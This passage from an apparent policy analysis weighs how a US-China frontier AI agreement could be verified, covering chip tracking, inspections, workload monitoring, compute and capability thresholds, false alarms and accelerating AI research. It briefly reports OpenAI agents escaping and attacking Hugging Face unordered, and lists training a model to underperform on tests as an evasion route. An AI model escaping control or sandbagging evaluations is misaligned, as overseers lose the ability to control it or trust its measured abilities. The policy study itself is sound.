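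Public information reveals who owns chips much more often than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that, of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner but had identified the sites of only 15%. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would locate more chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of the 4.5 million chips with no identified owner, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

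An outsider can also test any model that a company releases. By then, however, the company may have been using it internally for months.

### What stays hidden

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the abilities of secret internal systems are harder to monitor than those of systems in public use. Even the US government has only a limited view of American models. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before developers plan to release a powerful model to other trusted partners. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that companies should have to disclose systems above a certain level of ability at any stage of development.

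Algorithmic progress is even harder to observe. A better training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads and some files, and it can make the same chips produce a stronger model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research. Some would look for covert projects, while others would monitor declared organisations or the use of declared chips. The list is long partly because no single measurement could track research the way counting chips tracks hardware.

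Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, described a Google DeepMind method that made such training use network bandwidth about 100 times more efficiently. The less data the sites have to exchange, the less a developer needs a single large data centre that a satellite could photograph.

How small must a site be to escape notice? Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Their analysis gives roughly the following picture for sites that nobody has tried to disguise:

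| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellite images reveal most sites at the top of the table. Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centres in these images found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records become less useful below about the same size, because millions of ordinary commercial customers use as much power as a 100-chip site.

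A government that tried to hide a site could conceal a larger one than the table suggests, for example by installing the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure for undisguised sites comes from a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

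A site of 10,000 chips is large enough to matter. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would perform about 10²⁵ in a month. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. A hidden site could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten months. But it would have little capacity to spare for the experiments that developers do before a large training run, so matching the computation would not guarantee a model of the same quality.

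### Chip tracking

Tracking would follow each new AI chip from the factory to its data centre. This is promising because few companies can make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced processors, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors recorded every chip at each stage, they could notice when a shipment failed to arrive.

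Chips that companies bought before the agreement pose a harder problem. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese buyers acquire advanced chips through legal and illegal channels and get around export controls by renting computing power through the cloud. Smugglers have reason to falsify the records that a later search would use. The parties would need to find these chips early, because their owners could use a hidden stock from the first day of the agreement.

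Chip tracking shows how many chips each owner has and where they are, perhaps including chips the armed forces use, but not what anyone computes with them. Although a registry would expose fewer technical secrets than the other methods, a government may still hesitate to tell a rival where its most valuable data centres are.

### Inspection of data centres

Inspectors at a declared site can count the chips, check that switched-off machines stay off and look for unauthorised changes. They can begin with existing technology once they have permission to enter. Inspectors stationed there permanently could notice missing hardware within days. If they visit only occasionally, a violation could go unnoticed until the next visit. Several proposals therefore include challenge inspections, in which a party can demand access to a site it suspects.

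An inspector cannot tell what a rack of chips is computing by looking at it. A company could keep all its declared chips in place and use them at night for a forbidden training run. This may be the easiest violation to start, because the buildings, the power supply and the staff are already there.

A visitor may learn secrets such as how a company connects and guards its machines, and a dishonest inspector might try to steal the model itself. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on how to design such monitoring, requires that the monitoring not weaken a site's security.

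### Monitoring of workloads

To detect a forbidden run on declared chips, inspectors would have to check what the chips were computing. They could measure power use and network traffic from outside the chips, or rely on security features built into them. They could also ask the developer to record what it ran, and then rerun randomly chosen parts themselves. If the developer had used its chips for something else, the results would not match its records.

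Continuous measurements could raise an alarm while a run was still under way. Repeating parts of the work takes longer, but frequent checks of this kind could expose a false record within days or weeks. Either method would be far quicker than searching for a hidden building.

This technology is not yet ready for a treaty. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed a US-Chinese agreement called Plan A, thinks it needs one to two years of work, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offers a first high-level design and invites critics to find flaws before laboratory testing. The cost seems manageable. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the Plan A estimate as a few billion dollars for the initial hardware and perhaps 0.1–1%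 of the cost of each new data centre.

Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than money. The records could contain training methods, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and customers' data. Engineers are working on ways to confirm what the chips did without showing inspectors this information. The problem already arises within a single country. When the American evaluator METR assessed research at Anthropic in November, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

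### Whistleblowers and intelligence

People inside a project, spies, intercepted messages and hacked computers can reveal what no outside measurement would show, such as a better algorithm, a strong internal model or the purpose of an unmarked building. These are the main ways of finding violations that involve neither declared chips nor a conspicuous site.

How soon a whistleblower would reveal a violation is unpredictable. An employee might report a covert project in its first week, or no one might report it for years. Smaller projects employ fewer people who could talk, and anyone who told a foreign government about a secret state programme would risk prosecution as a spy. Governments could agree to protect whistleblowers, but this would only help if employees believed that their own government would keep its promise.

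Intelligence services already do this kind of work, though perhaps not well enough for AI. In June 2025, Scher and Thiergart rated hacking to assess secret internal models as moderately feasible, with one to three years of development. A successful operation also creates the difficulty Iran faced, because a government may be sure of a violation yet unable to persuade anyone else without exposing its source.

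The most recent joint assessment of these methods is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western co-authors that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. The paper divides verification into approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and treats the three as complementary. It finds that the methods vary in maturity, and that practical, mutually acceptable arrangements will require more research, testing and work with public authorities and companies. This assessment of verification as a whole is cautious, but it leaves room for the parties to start with the simpler methods.

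### Monitoring in the MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's own treaty proposal combines all four methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them.

Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips by comparing sales records, compulsory declarations and electricity use, then using challenge inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and would begin by distinguishing the training of new models from the use of existing ones. As tamper-resistant monitoring devices became available, fewer inspections would be needed and owners could use their chips more freely. Interviews and whistleblowers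 would help to check separate limits on research. The draft also gives special support to independent checks by Washington and Beijing, so neither would have to rely on an international body's assurance that the other was complying.

Under the draft, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. This low limit makes sense given the draft's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to perform that many operations, whereas a hidden site with 10,000 would need about three days.

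The strict limit makes violations harder to detect, because no satellite could find 16 chips in an office, or even 100 in a container. The coalition would depend on sales records and informants to enforce the limit, and would probably miss some small collections. That would be tolerable as long as their owners could not combine them into something larger. Scher and colleagues believe the proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI could make it less effective.

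### How long could a covert project last?

Published estimates deal more with how long a covert project would need to become dangerous than with how long it could stay hidden. The AI Futures Project expects that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The group calculates that if either country hid the other 1.5% and used them all to build the most dangerous AI it could, that country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

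This is a fairly generous allowance for cheating. Of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, 1.5% would be about 300,000, more than in the largest concealed site that Koopmanschap and Barten considered. Rodriguez and Cox explain that the allowance is this generous because about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that their owners could declare, and because a project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones.

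The estimate depends on computing power remaining the bottleneck. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that presents Plan A, one critic argued that researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centres would then come too late. Another participant pointed out that keeping the algorithm secret would not solve the problem if both governments had it, because each could run it without the other knowing.

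A response in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* defends the plan by arguing that sudden improvements that work with far less computation than the frontier are rare, and that there is no reason to expect more of them under the agreement. The historical record supports this, but people did most of the research in that period, so the record may be a poor guide once AI systems do much of the work. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write parts of the plan, concedes that an agreement between distrustful powers would become impossible once academic-grade hardware could train a dangerous model. The plan therefore aims to finish within a decade or two.

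Espionage might also expose a large secret project long before it succeeded. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a report which found that neither AI labs nor existing data centres could stop a capable state from stealing model weights. A spy who can copy a model can also learn that it exists. But the report was about commercial labs that had grown quickly and had many people coming and going. A government breaking an agreement would probably choose a smaller staff and a more isolated site, and accept slower progress.

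A violator who wants the other side to keep complying must also keep the violation hidden for as long as it lasts. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* bases its design on this. Monitoring can deter violations without making them impossible, provided that the chance of detection, combined with the consequences of being caught, outweighs the expected gain.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) put numbers on this idea. Gan considered a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind, in which the follower secretly resumes development. The leader must notice and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months to do so, twice its original lead, because the follower can no longer learn from new advances by the leader.

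That window shrinks as the pause continues. Gan assumes that each country's stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a violator that starts later can move faster. The leader has 8.6 months after one year of compliance and only 5.7 after two. Monitoring that guaranteed detection within ten months would be fast enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader from the start, the window would be 4.4 months.

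Gan's threshold for deterrence at the start of the pause is a 32% chance of catching the violator within the window. That is enough because discovery would bring back a costly and dangerous race. At this threshold, a violation could go unnoticed for about 31 months on average. However, a government that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either party would be willing to pay for in Gan's example.

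These results depend on assumed values and are not forecasts. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month window from judgements by the AI Futures Project, and chose illustrative values for winning and surviving. With the chosen cost of monitoring, the agreement can last almost 19 months. Halving that cost extends the maximum to nearly 32 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement.

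## What counts as a violation

A government that notices a suspicious act must still decide whether the act broke the agreement. If the two sides interpret a limit differently, one may retaliate for something the other believed was allowed. The side that suffers the retaliation will then see it as the first violation.

### Gas at Ypres

In a declaration signed at The Hague in 1899, the main European powers promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Germany argued that it had not broken the declaration because the gas came from cylinders, not projectiles.

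Britain and France responded with gas as soon as they could produce it. According to Morrow's IILJ draft, they also used cylinders at first, and in February 1916 France became the first to break the explicit ban on gas shells. Morrow calls the German argument a self-interested interpretation. Such arguments let a state test the limits of a rule, and they make its enemy doubt that it will interpret any other rule honestly.

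The Geneva Protocol of 1925 ruled out the German argument by banning the use of gas however an army delivered it. "No gas" is an easier rule to apply than "no gas from shells", because the victims do not need to know how the gas reached them.

Even a precise line can mislead. In April 1982 Britain declared a 200-mile zone around the Falkland Islands in which Argentine warships were liable to attack. On 2 May, after the British cabinet had changed the rules of engagement, a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano* outside the zone, killing more than 300 sailors. The legal scholar Howard Levie judged the attack lawful because the cruiser threatened the British task force. Morrow adds that no treaty obliges a state to create zones where enemy ships are safe. Many people still thought that declaring the zone had implied a promise not to attack ships outside it. Developers would probably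 read a published AI threshold in a similar way and assume that anything below it was allowed.

### Acts that nobody ordered

Governments at war also have to work out whether an enemy soldier was following orders. Early in 1942 Japan said it would apply the 1929 convention on prisoners, which it had not ratified, with any necessary changes. The Allies could not inspect the camps, so they had to judge this promise largely by how Japanese soldiers behaved on the battlefield.

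Retaliating for a crime that the other government did not want can start a spiral of reprisals, but ignoring it gives that government less reason to discipline its men. This dilemma may be one reason compliance was worst where any soldier could commit a violation alone.

Morrow found no significant difference in how strongly states responded to crimes by individuals and to violations that were official policy. If anything, they responded more strongly to individual crimes. He suggests that retaliation may not change the mind of a government that has already decided to violate a rule, but may persuade a careless one to control its soldiers.

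The scale of the violations gives some clue to whether individuals or state policy was responsible. When individuals committed them, their side's compliance was still high about two-thirds of the time. When they were state policy, compliance was low or absent in nearly three-fifths of cases. This would help a government more in judging a long pattern of violations than a single incident.

Ypres suggests that clear rules should make reciprocity work better, but Morrow found little sign of this when both sides had ratified the treaty. However, both sides had high or full compliance in all ten disputed cases behind that result, so the cases cannot show how a state would respond to a grave but arguable violation. Clearer violations did bring stronger responses when the two sides had not both ratified. Joint ratification may already give states enough of a common understanding, but ten mild cases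 are too few to tell.

### Possible lines for AI

An agreement on frontier AI could limit the computation used in training, the abilities of the finished model, the speed at which AI improves AI, or the research developers do.

| What the agreement limits | Who could measure it | How a developer could get round it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Inspectors with access to chips and records | Split one run into several, or improve the model in ways the rule does not count | Better algorithms achieve more with the same computation |
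| Measured abilities | Government testers or independent evaluators | Train the model to do badly on the test, or test it without its best tools | Models outgrow the tests |
| Speed of AI-driven research | Mainly the developer, perhaps with outside evaluators inside the company | Choose a favourable measure, or keep a human in a token role | The normal pace changes as AI does more of the work |
| Kinds of research | Inspectors who interview staff and check how the company uses its chips | Relabel the work | New methods fall outside the definitions |

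### Training computation

Computation is the easiest of these to write into a treaty because it can be expressed as a single number. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for any run above 10²². An honest developer would have to declare any run larger than a hundredth of the banned size, so accidental violations should be rare.

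Governments have set higher thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites the EU's AI Act, which places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US export framework, since withdrawn, that used 10²⁶. The paper estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. A threshold that covers only a few exceptional models when negotiators choose it may therefore cover ordinary ones a few years later.

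A dangerous model may also fall below a compute threshold. California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that greater efficiency could produce riskier models that stay under it. Starting in 2027, the law requires annual reports on whether its definitions still work.

The warning now looks well founded. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the year's Claude releases were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some of these advanced the frontier. A treaty that banned only larger training runs would have allowed them.

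On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computation, and noted that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply pointed out that Kaplan had said "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Both points are fair. The figure is a strong argument against a limit of 10²⁶, but a weaker one against a limit of 10²⁴.

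Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. A rival government that relied on such estimates might accuse a company of breaking a limit it had kept.

The lower limit would become less useful as algorithms improved. If better algorithms made each operation six times as productive every year, a run of 10²⁴ operations would match one of today's runs of 10²⁶ in a little over two and a half years. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by restricting research on algorithms and by letting the parties change the thresholds. But governments would have to agree on each revision, and they might disagree about how fast algorithms were improving. A government that refused to lower the limit would not be committing a violation.

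Even the word "compute" is ambiguous. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes the total number of operations from hardware capacity, the number of operations the available chips can perform each second. Developing a better way to spread work across many chips may take few operations but a lot of hardware, so a limit on operations alone would not restrict such research.

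### Measured abilities

A limit on abilities addresses what people fear more directly, but governments would have to agree on a test. The US executive order of June 2026 provides for a test that measures skill at cyberattacks and determines which systems count as "covered frontier models". According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the test is classified because publishing the threshold could reveal information about American cyber operations. That may be reasonable for a domestic review, but China could not comply with a threshold it was not allowed to know.

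According to the Asia Society, the deeper problem is that neither the US nor China has an evaluator with clear authority. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows more about testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it has no power to regulate them. The two governments would need bodies that could agree on a result and had enough authority to act on it.

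Tests also become outdated quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. A human comparison at that length takes more than three working days of a skilled person's time for each attempt.

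Developers can also cross a limit on capabilities by accident, because they do not know exactly what a model can do until they have trained and tested it. A limit on the number of training operations avoids this problem, since a developer can count them and stop before reaching it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss, a measure that lies between computation and ability. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Researchers often express it as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until it could understand and monitor its systems well enough.

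Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for pacing, but thought it much better than computation alone because it captures gains in efficiency. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but listed drawbacks to using loss as a limit. He also explains that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models more capable in that stage. Results also depend on the text used for the measurement, and OpenAI used its own code, so a rival could not repeat the measurement without access to that code.

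### The speed of AI-driven research

The speed of automated AI research is hard to measure even from inside a company. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain. A foreign government with less access would have even more reason to be uncertain.

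Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for such acceleration, which applies if the company observes it or expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

It is sensible for a company to take precautions when it expects progress to accelerate, because waiting for proof could mean acting too late. But that expectation would work badly as a limit between rivals, because honest forecasters can disagree and a company that wanted to avoid the limit could forecast slower progress. An agreement could use expected acceleration to trigger consultations and count as a violation only something that both sides can observe.

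Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes some candidate measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures. This would make the figures more credible, though a foreign government might still want its own evaluators.

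*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California in November, sets out recommendations that would go further by letting the state cap recursive self-improvement. It describes this as a model designing its own successor "without human input". If a law used those words literally, a company might escape it by having one engineer approve each design, and its defense would be much like Germany's argument about cylinders.

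California has already seen that a legal threshold can exclude the kind of incident it was meant to cover. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that when OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. California can amend its law, but two rival governments would have to negotiate any change to a shared threshold, probably while arguing about the incident that had made it necessary.

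### Kinds of research

An agreement could instead ban particular work. The MIRI draft prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. But the same experiment can serve several purposes. A method for making models more reliable may improve safety and also make them better at research.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the computing power that companies spend on improving AI. They want a definition of “capabilities activities” that still works when companies rename or rearrange projects to avoid it, and that reasonable experts would largely agree on. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They propose a narrower one, partly so companies can use their remaining computing power for safety work, but they would rather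 restrict harmless work than let harmful work through.

This is a good rule for a regulator, but it could strain a reciprocal agreement. The more harmless work a definition forbids, the more often a government will catch its rival breaking the rule without threatening anyone. It must then either retaliate over a trivial violation or let it pass and make it less clear what counts as a violation. Westover and Sheffield also treat work that uses little computation as negligible. That makes the rule easier to apply, but it would miss an important idea that needed only small experiments.

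### Companies and soldiers

If a company secretly trained a forbidden model, its government would have to persuade its rival that it had not ordered or tolerated the violation, as governments have had to do in war. Such a violation could easily happen, because private firms drive frontier AI development and the US government's review of new models is voluntary.

But governments can watch companies much more easily than they can watch soldiers. An army may have millions of men, each of whom can commit a crime in seconds. Only a few companies can train frontier models, and a large training run needs many chips and usually takes weeks or months. A rival would therefore be less willing to believe that a government had not known about a violation.

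A violation in AI development may also benefit the state. A government usually gains nothing when one of its soldiers loots a house, but if a company trains a forbidden model, the government could punish the company and keep the model. Prosecuting the company would not reassure the other side unless someone could also show that the company had deleted the model or locked it away, and it is hard to prove that no copies remain.

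AI adds a possible source of violations that armies do not have, the AI system itself. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents carried out an attack that neither the company nor the government had ordered. A rival that saw only the attack would have to consider whether it came from a state, a company or a system outside the control of both.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose that monitoring wrongly reports a violation in 5% of quarters, and that both sides follow permanent retaliation. The 5% is an assumption, since nobody has operated such monitoring between rival powers. Five years contain 20 quarters, so the chance that two states that never violate the agreement will still be keeping it at the end is

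0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If each state separately had a 5% chance of wrongly accusing the other, the figure would fall to 13%.

One remedy is to retaliate only after two alarms in a row. If errors are independent, the agreement would then have a better than 95% chance of lasting five years, but real violations would go unanswered for longer. The table compares the two rules using the standard payoffs and a δ of 0.9 per quarter. The last two rows assume the violator continues until the other side retaliates.

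| | Retaliate after one alarm | Retaliate after two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an agreement nobody violates lasts five years | 36% | more than 95% |
| Average delay if monitoring detects a real violation in half of quarters | 6 months | 18 months |
| Lowest chance of detection per quarter that still deters | 21% | 42% |

Waiting for a second alarm therefore requires monitoring that is about twice as likely to detect a violation in any one quarter. A second alarm also makes an accusation more credible. If a government thinks there is a 1% chance that its rival is violating the agreement, and its monitoring detects half of real violations, one alarm raises that chance to only about 9%, while two in a row raise it to about 50%.

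These calculations assume that one false alarm does not make another more likely. But a lawful data centre with unusual power use might look suspicious every quarter, in which case a second alarm from the same site would add little information.

More seriously, a violator could exploit the rule by stopping for a quarter after each alarm and then starting again, because it would rarely trigger two alarms in a row. With the same payoffs, this strategy yields about 3.5 a round, compared with about 3 for complying, even if monitoring detects every violation. A company could do much the same by pausing a training run and resuming it later.

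Letting one alarm trigger an inspection would be safer. If inspectors cleared nine out of ten false alarms, the chance of mistaken retaliation would fall to 0.5% a quarter, and the agreement would have about a 90% chance of lasting five years. The only added delay would be the time the inspection took. But inspectors can resolve only disputes about facts. They could establish that a run had used 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of them in reinforcement learning. The parties would still need to have agreed beforehand whether that third counted towards the limit.

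## How much one violation can gain

A violation can benefit the violator even if inspectors find it and both governments recognise it, as long as the violator gains enough before the other side responds. In the basic model, the violator is assumed to keep no advantage afterwards. Many wartime violations fit this assumption because the enemy soon learned to protect itself or used the same weapon. But a better AI system might help its owner build a still better one, so the advantage could outlast the violation.

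### Gas and gas masks

The French and Algerian soldiers facing the German chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915 fled, leaving a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line. The Germans advanced about three kilometres that evening and then stopped. Their commanders had treated the attack largely as a trial and had few reserves ready.

The surprise soon wore off. Two days later, Canadian soldiers held wet cloths over their mouths during a second attack and kept fighting. Within weeks the British army was issuing chemically treated pads, and by the summer it had hoods that covered the whole head. In September, five months after Ypres, Britain released chlorine of its own at Loos. In December Germany used phosgene, a deadlier gas, against the British, whose newer hoods already gave some protection.

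Mustard gas, which Germany introduced in July 1917, stayed useful for longer. It burned the skin and lingered on the ground, so a mask was not enough. France did not fire its own mustard-gas shells until June 1918, but this eleven-month lead did not win Germany the war.

A weaker enemy cannot adapt so quickly. Iran had too few good masks and little or no gas, and Iraq kept gassing Iranian troops until the war ended in 1988. That April, Iraq used gas to recapture the Faw peninsula, one of several victories shortly before the ceasefire. Gas was not the only reason for those victories, but Iraq's advantage had lasted for years. The gain from a violation is therefore brief only if the victim has the industry to respond. In AI, the United States and China both have such an industry, although China has fewer advanced chips.

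### One battle from victory

Even a brief advantage can be enough to win the war for a side that is already close to winning. In Morrow's model of war as a series of battles, the next battle matters more the closer a side is to winning.

Suppose that ten steps separate defeat from victory, the armies are evenly matched, victory is worth 1, and each battle lowers each side's payoff by 0.005. Winning the next battle rather than losing it is then worth 0.12 to a side one step from defeat, 0.20 to a side halfway along, and 0.28 to a side one step from victory. If violating the rules raises the chance of winning a battle by 5 percentage points and lowers the violator's payoff by 0.012, a side will violate them when winning rather than losing is worth more than 0.012/0.05, or 0.24. It will therefore comply until it is two steps from victory. The threat of retaliation is also weaker near victory,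 because the enemy cannot respond after a battle that ends the war.

This exception has little historical support, since no side that was clearly winning committed any of the late first violations that Morrow found. A side that expects to win anyway may see little need to break the rules. The exception could matter more in AI, where two developers might be close to a decisive advantage at the same time, with neither sure of getting there first.

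### Why AI gains might accumulate

AI systems already write much of the code at the leading companies and help run experiments, so a better system may shorten the time needed to build its successor.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this feedback loop into stages. A more capable model does more research work, and that work, combined with experiments run on chips, produces a still more capable model. With a fixed number of chips, progress keeps accelerating only if each turn of the loop improves the model enough to make the next turn faster. The loop slows down if ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

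The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, which examined Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Its researchers studied data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

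Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute does not account for the doubled pace METR estimated. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The size of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies.

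The result surprised professional forecasters of AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive of their models. Governments could easily be as wrong when estimating what a violation would gain.

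Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR could state its main conclusions and disclose which ones relied on the redacted evidence. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". If the company is right, competitors could use some of what it has learned, which would shrink its lead.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the argument that progress made a single jump and otherwise kept its old pace fails once unreleased models are included. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue this, so a rival government that saw only those models could underestimate how far ahead a violator had moved.

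Even the developer may be late to notice that its models have crossed a capability threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

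### How far chips limit the feedback

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Model capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both research labour and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

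**pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)**

With the same chips, doubling the pace of research takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Allowing for that, Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff have informally reported about 12 times, but people often misjudge their own productivity.

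Under this formula, a covert project would benefit much less. Suppose a country hid 1.5% of its chips, the allowance in the AI Futures Project's plan, and AI multiplied its research labour by ten. Algorithms would then improve at √(10 × 0.015), or about 39%, of the pace its human researchers could achieve with all the chips. The true figure would be lower, because the AI researchers would also need chips to run on. This limit would not apply to a violation on declared chips, so inspectors have good reason to monitor how those chips are used as well as search for hidden ones.

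It is less clear how soon a shortage of chips would slow even a large developer. Davidson argues that a doubling of progress rules out the strongest claims about such bottlenecks, but that bottlenecks could still appear later. Some algorithms may work only in larger training runs, which would also slow progress if compute stopped growing. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part of the argument that matters most for accumulating gains.

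### What six months alone would bring

If a violator kept up the 3.6-month doubling of time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues estimate while its rival stood still, its time horizon would grow by a factor of

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

in six months, and by a factor of 10 in twelve. Under an agreement that halved the pace instead of stopping progress, a violator would need the full year to get 3.2 times ahead.

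The doubling time appears fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task, and it changed by less than 10% in every version. An error of that size would put the six-month factor between about 2.9 and 3.6. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

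A model with ten times the time horizon can complete tasks that take a skilled person ten times as long, with the same 50% success rate. Time horizon does not measure how many tasks the model can do, how much each is worth, or how often a mistake would be disastrous, so a tenfold increase does not make a country ten times as powerful. A rival with the weaker model might get the same result by dividing the work into shorter tasks and having people check each one.

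Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were of nearly the same difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose more steadily with the logarithm of human time, so this objection is weaker for models already past it.

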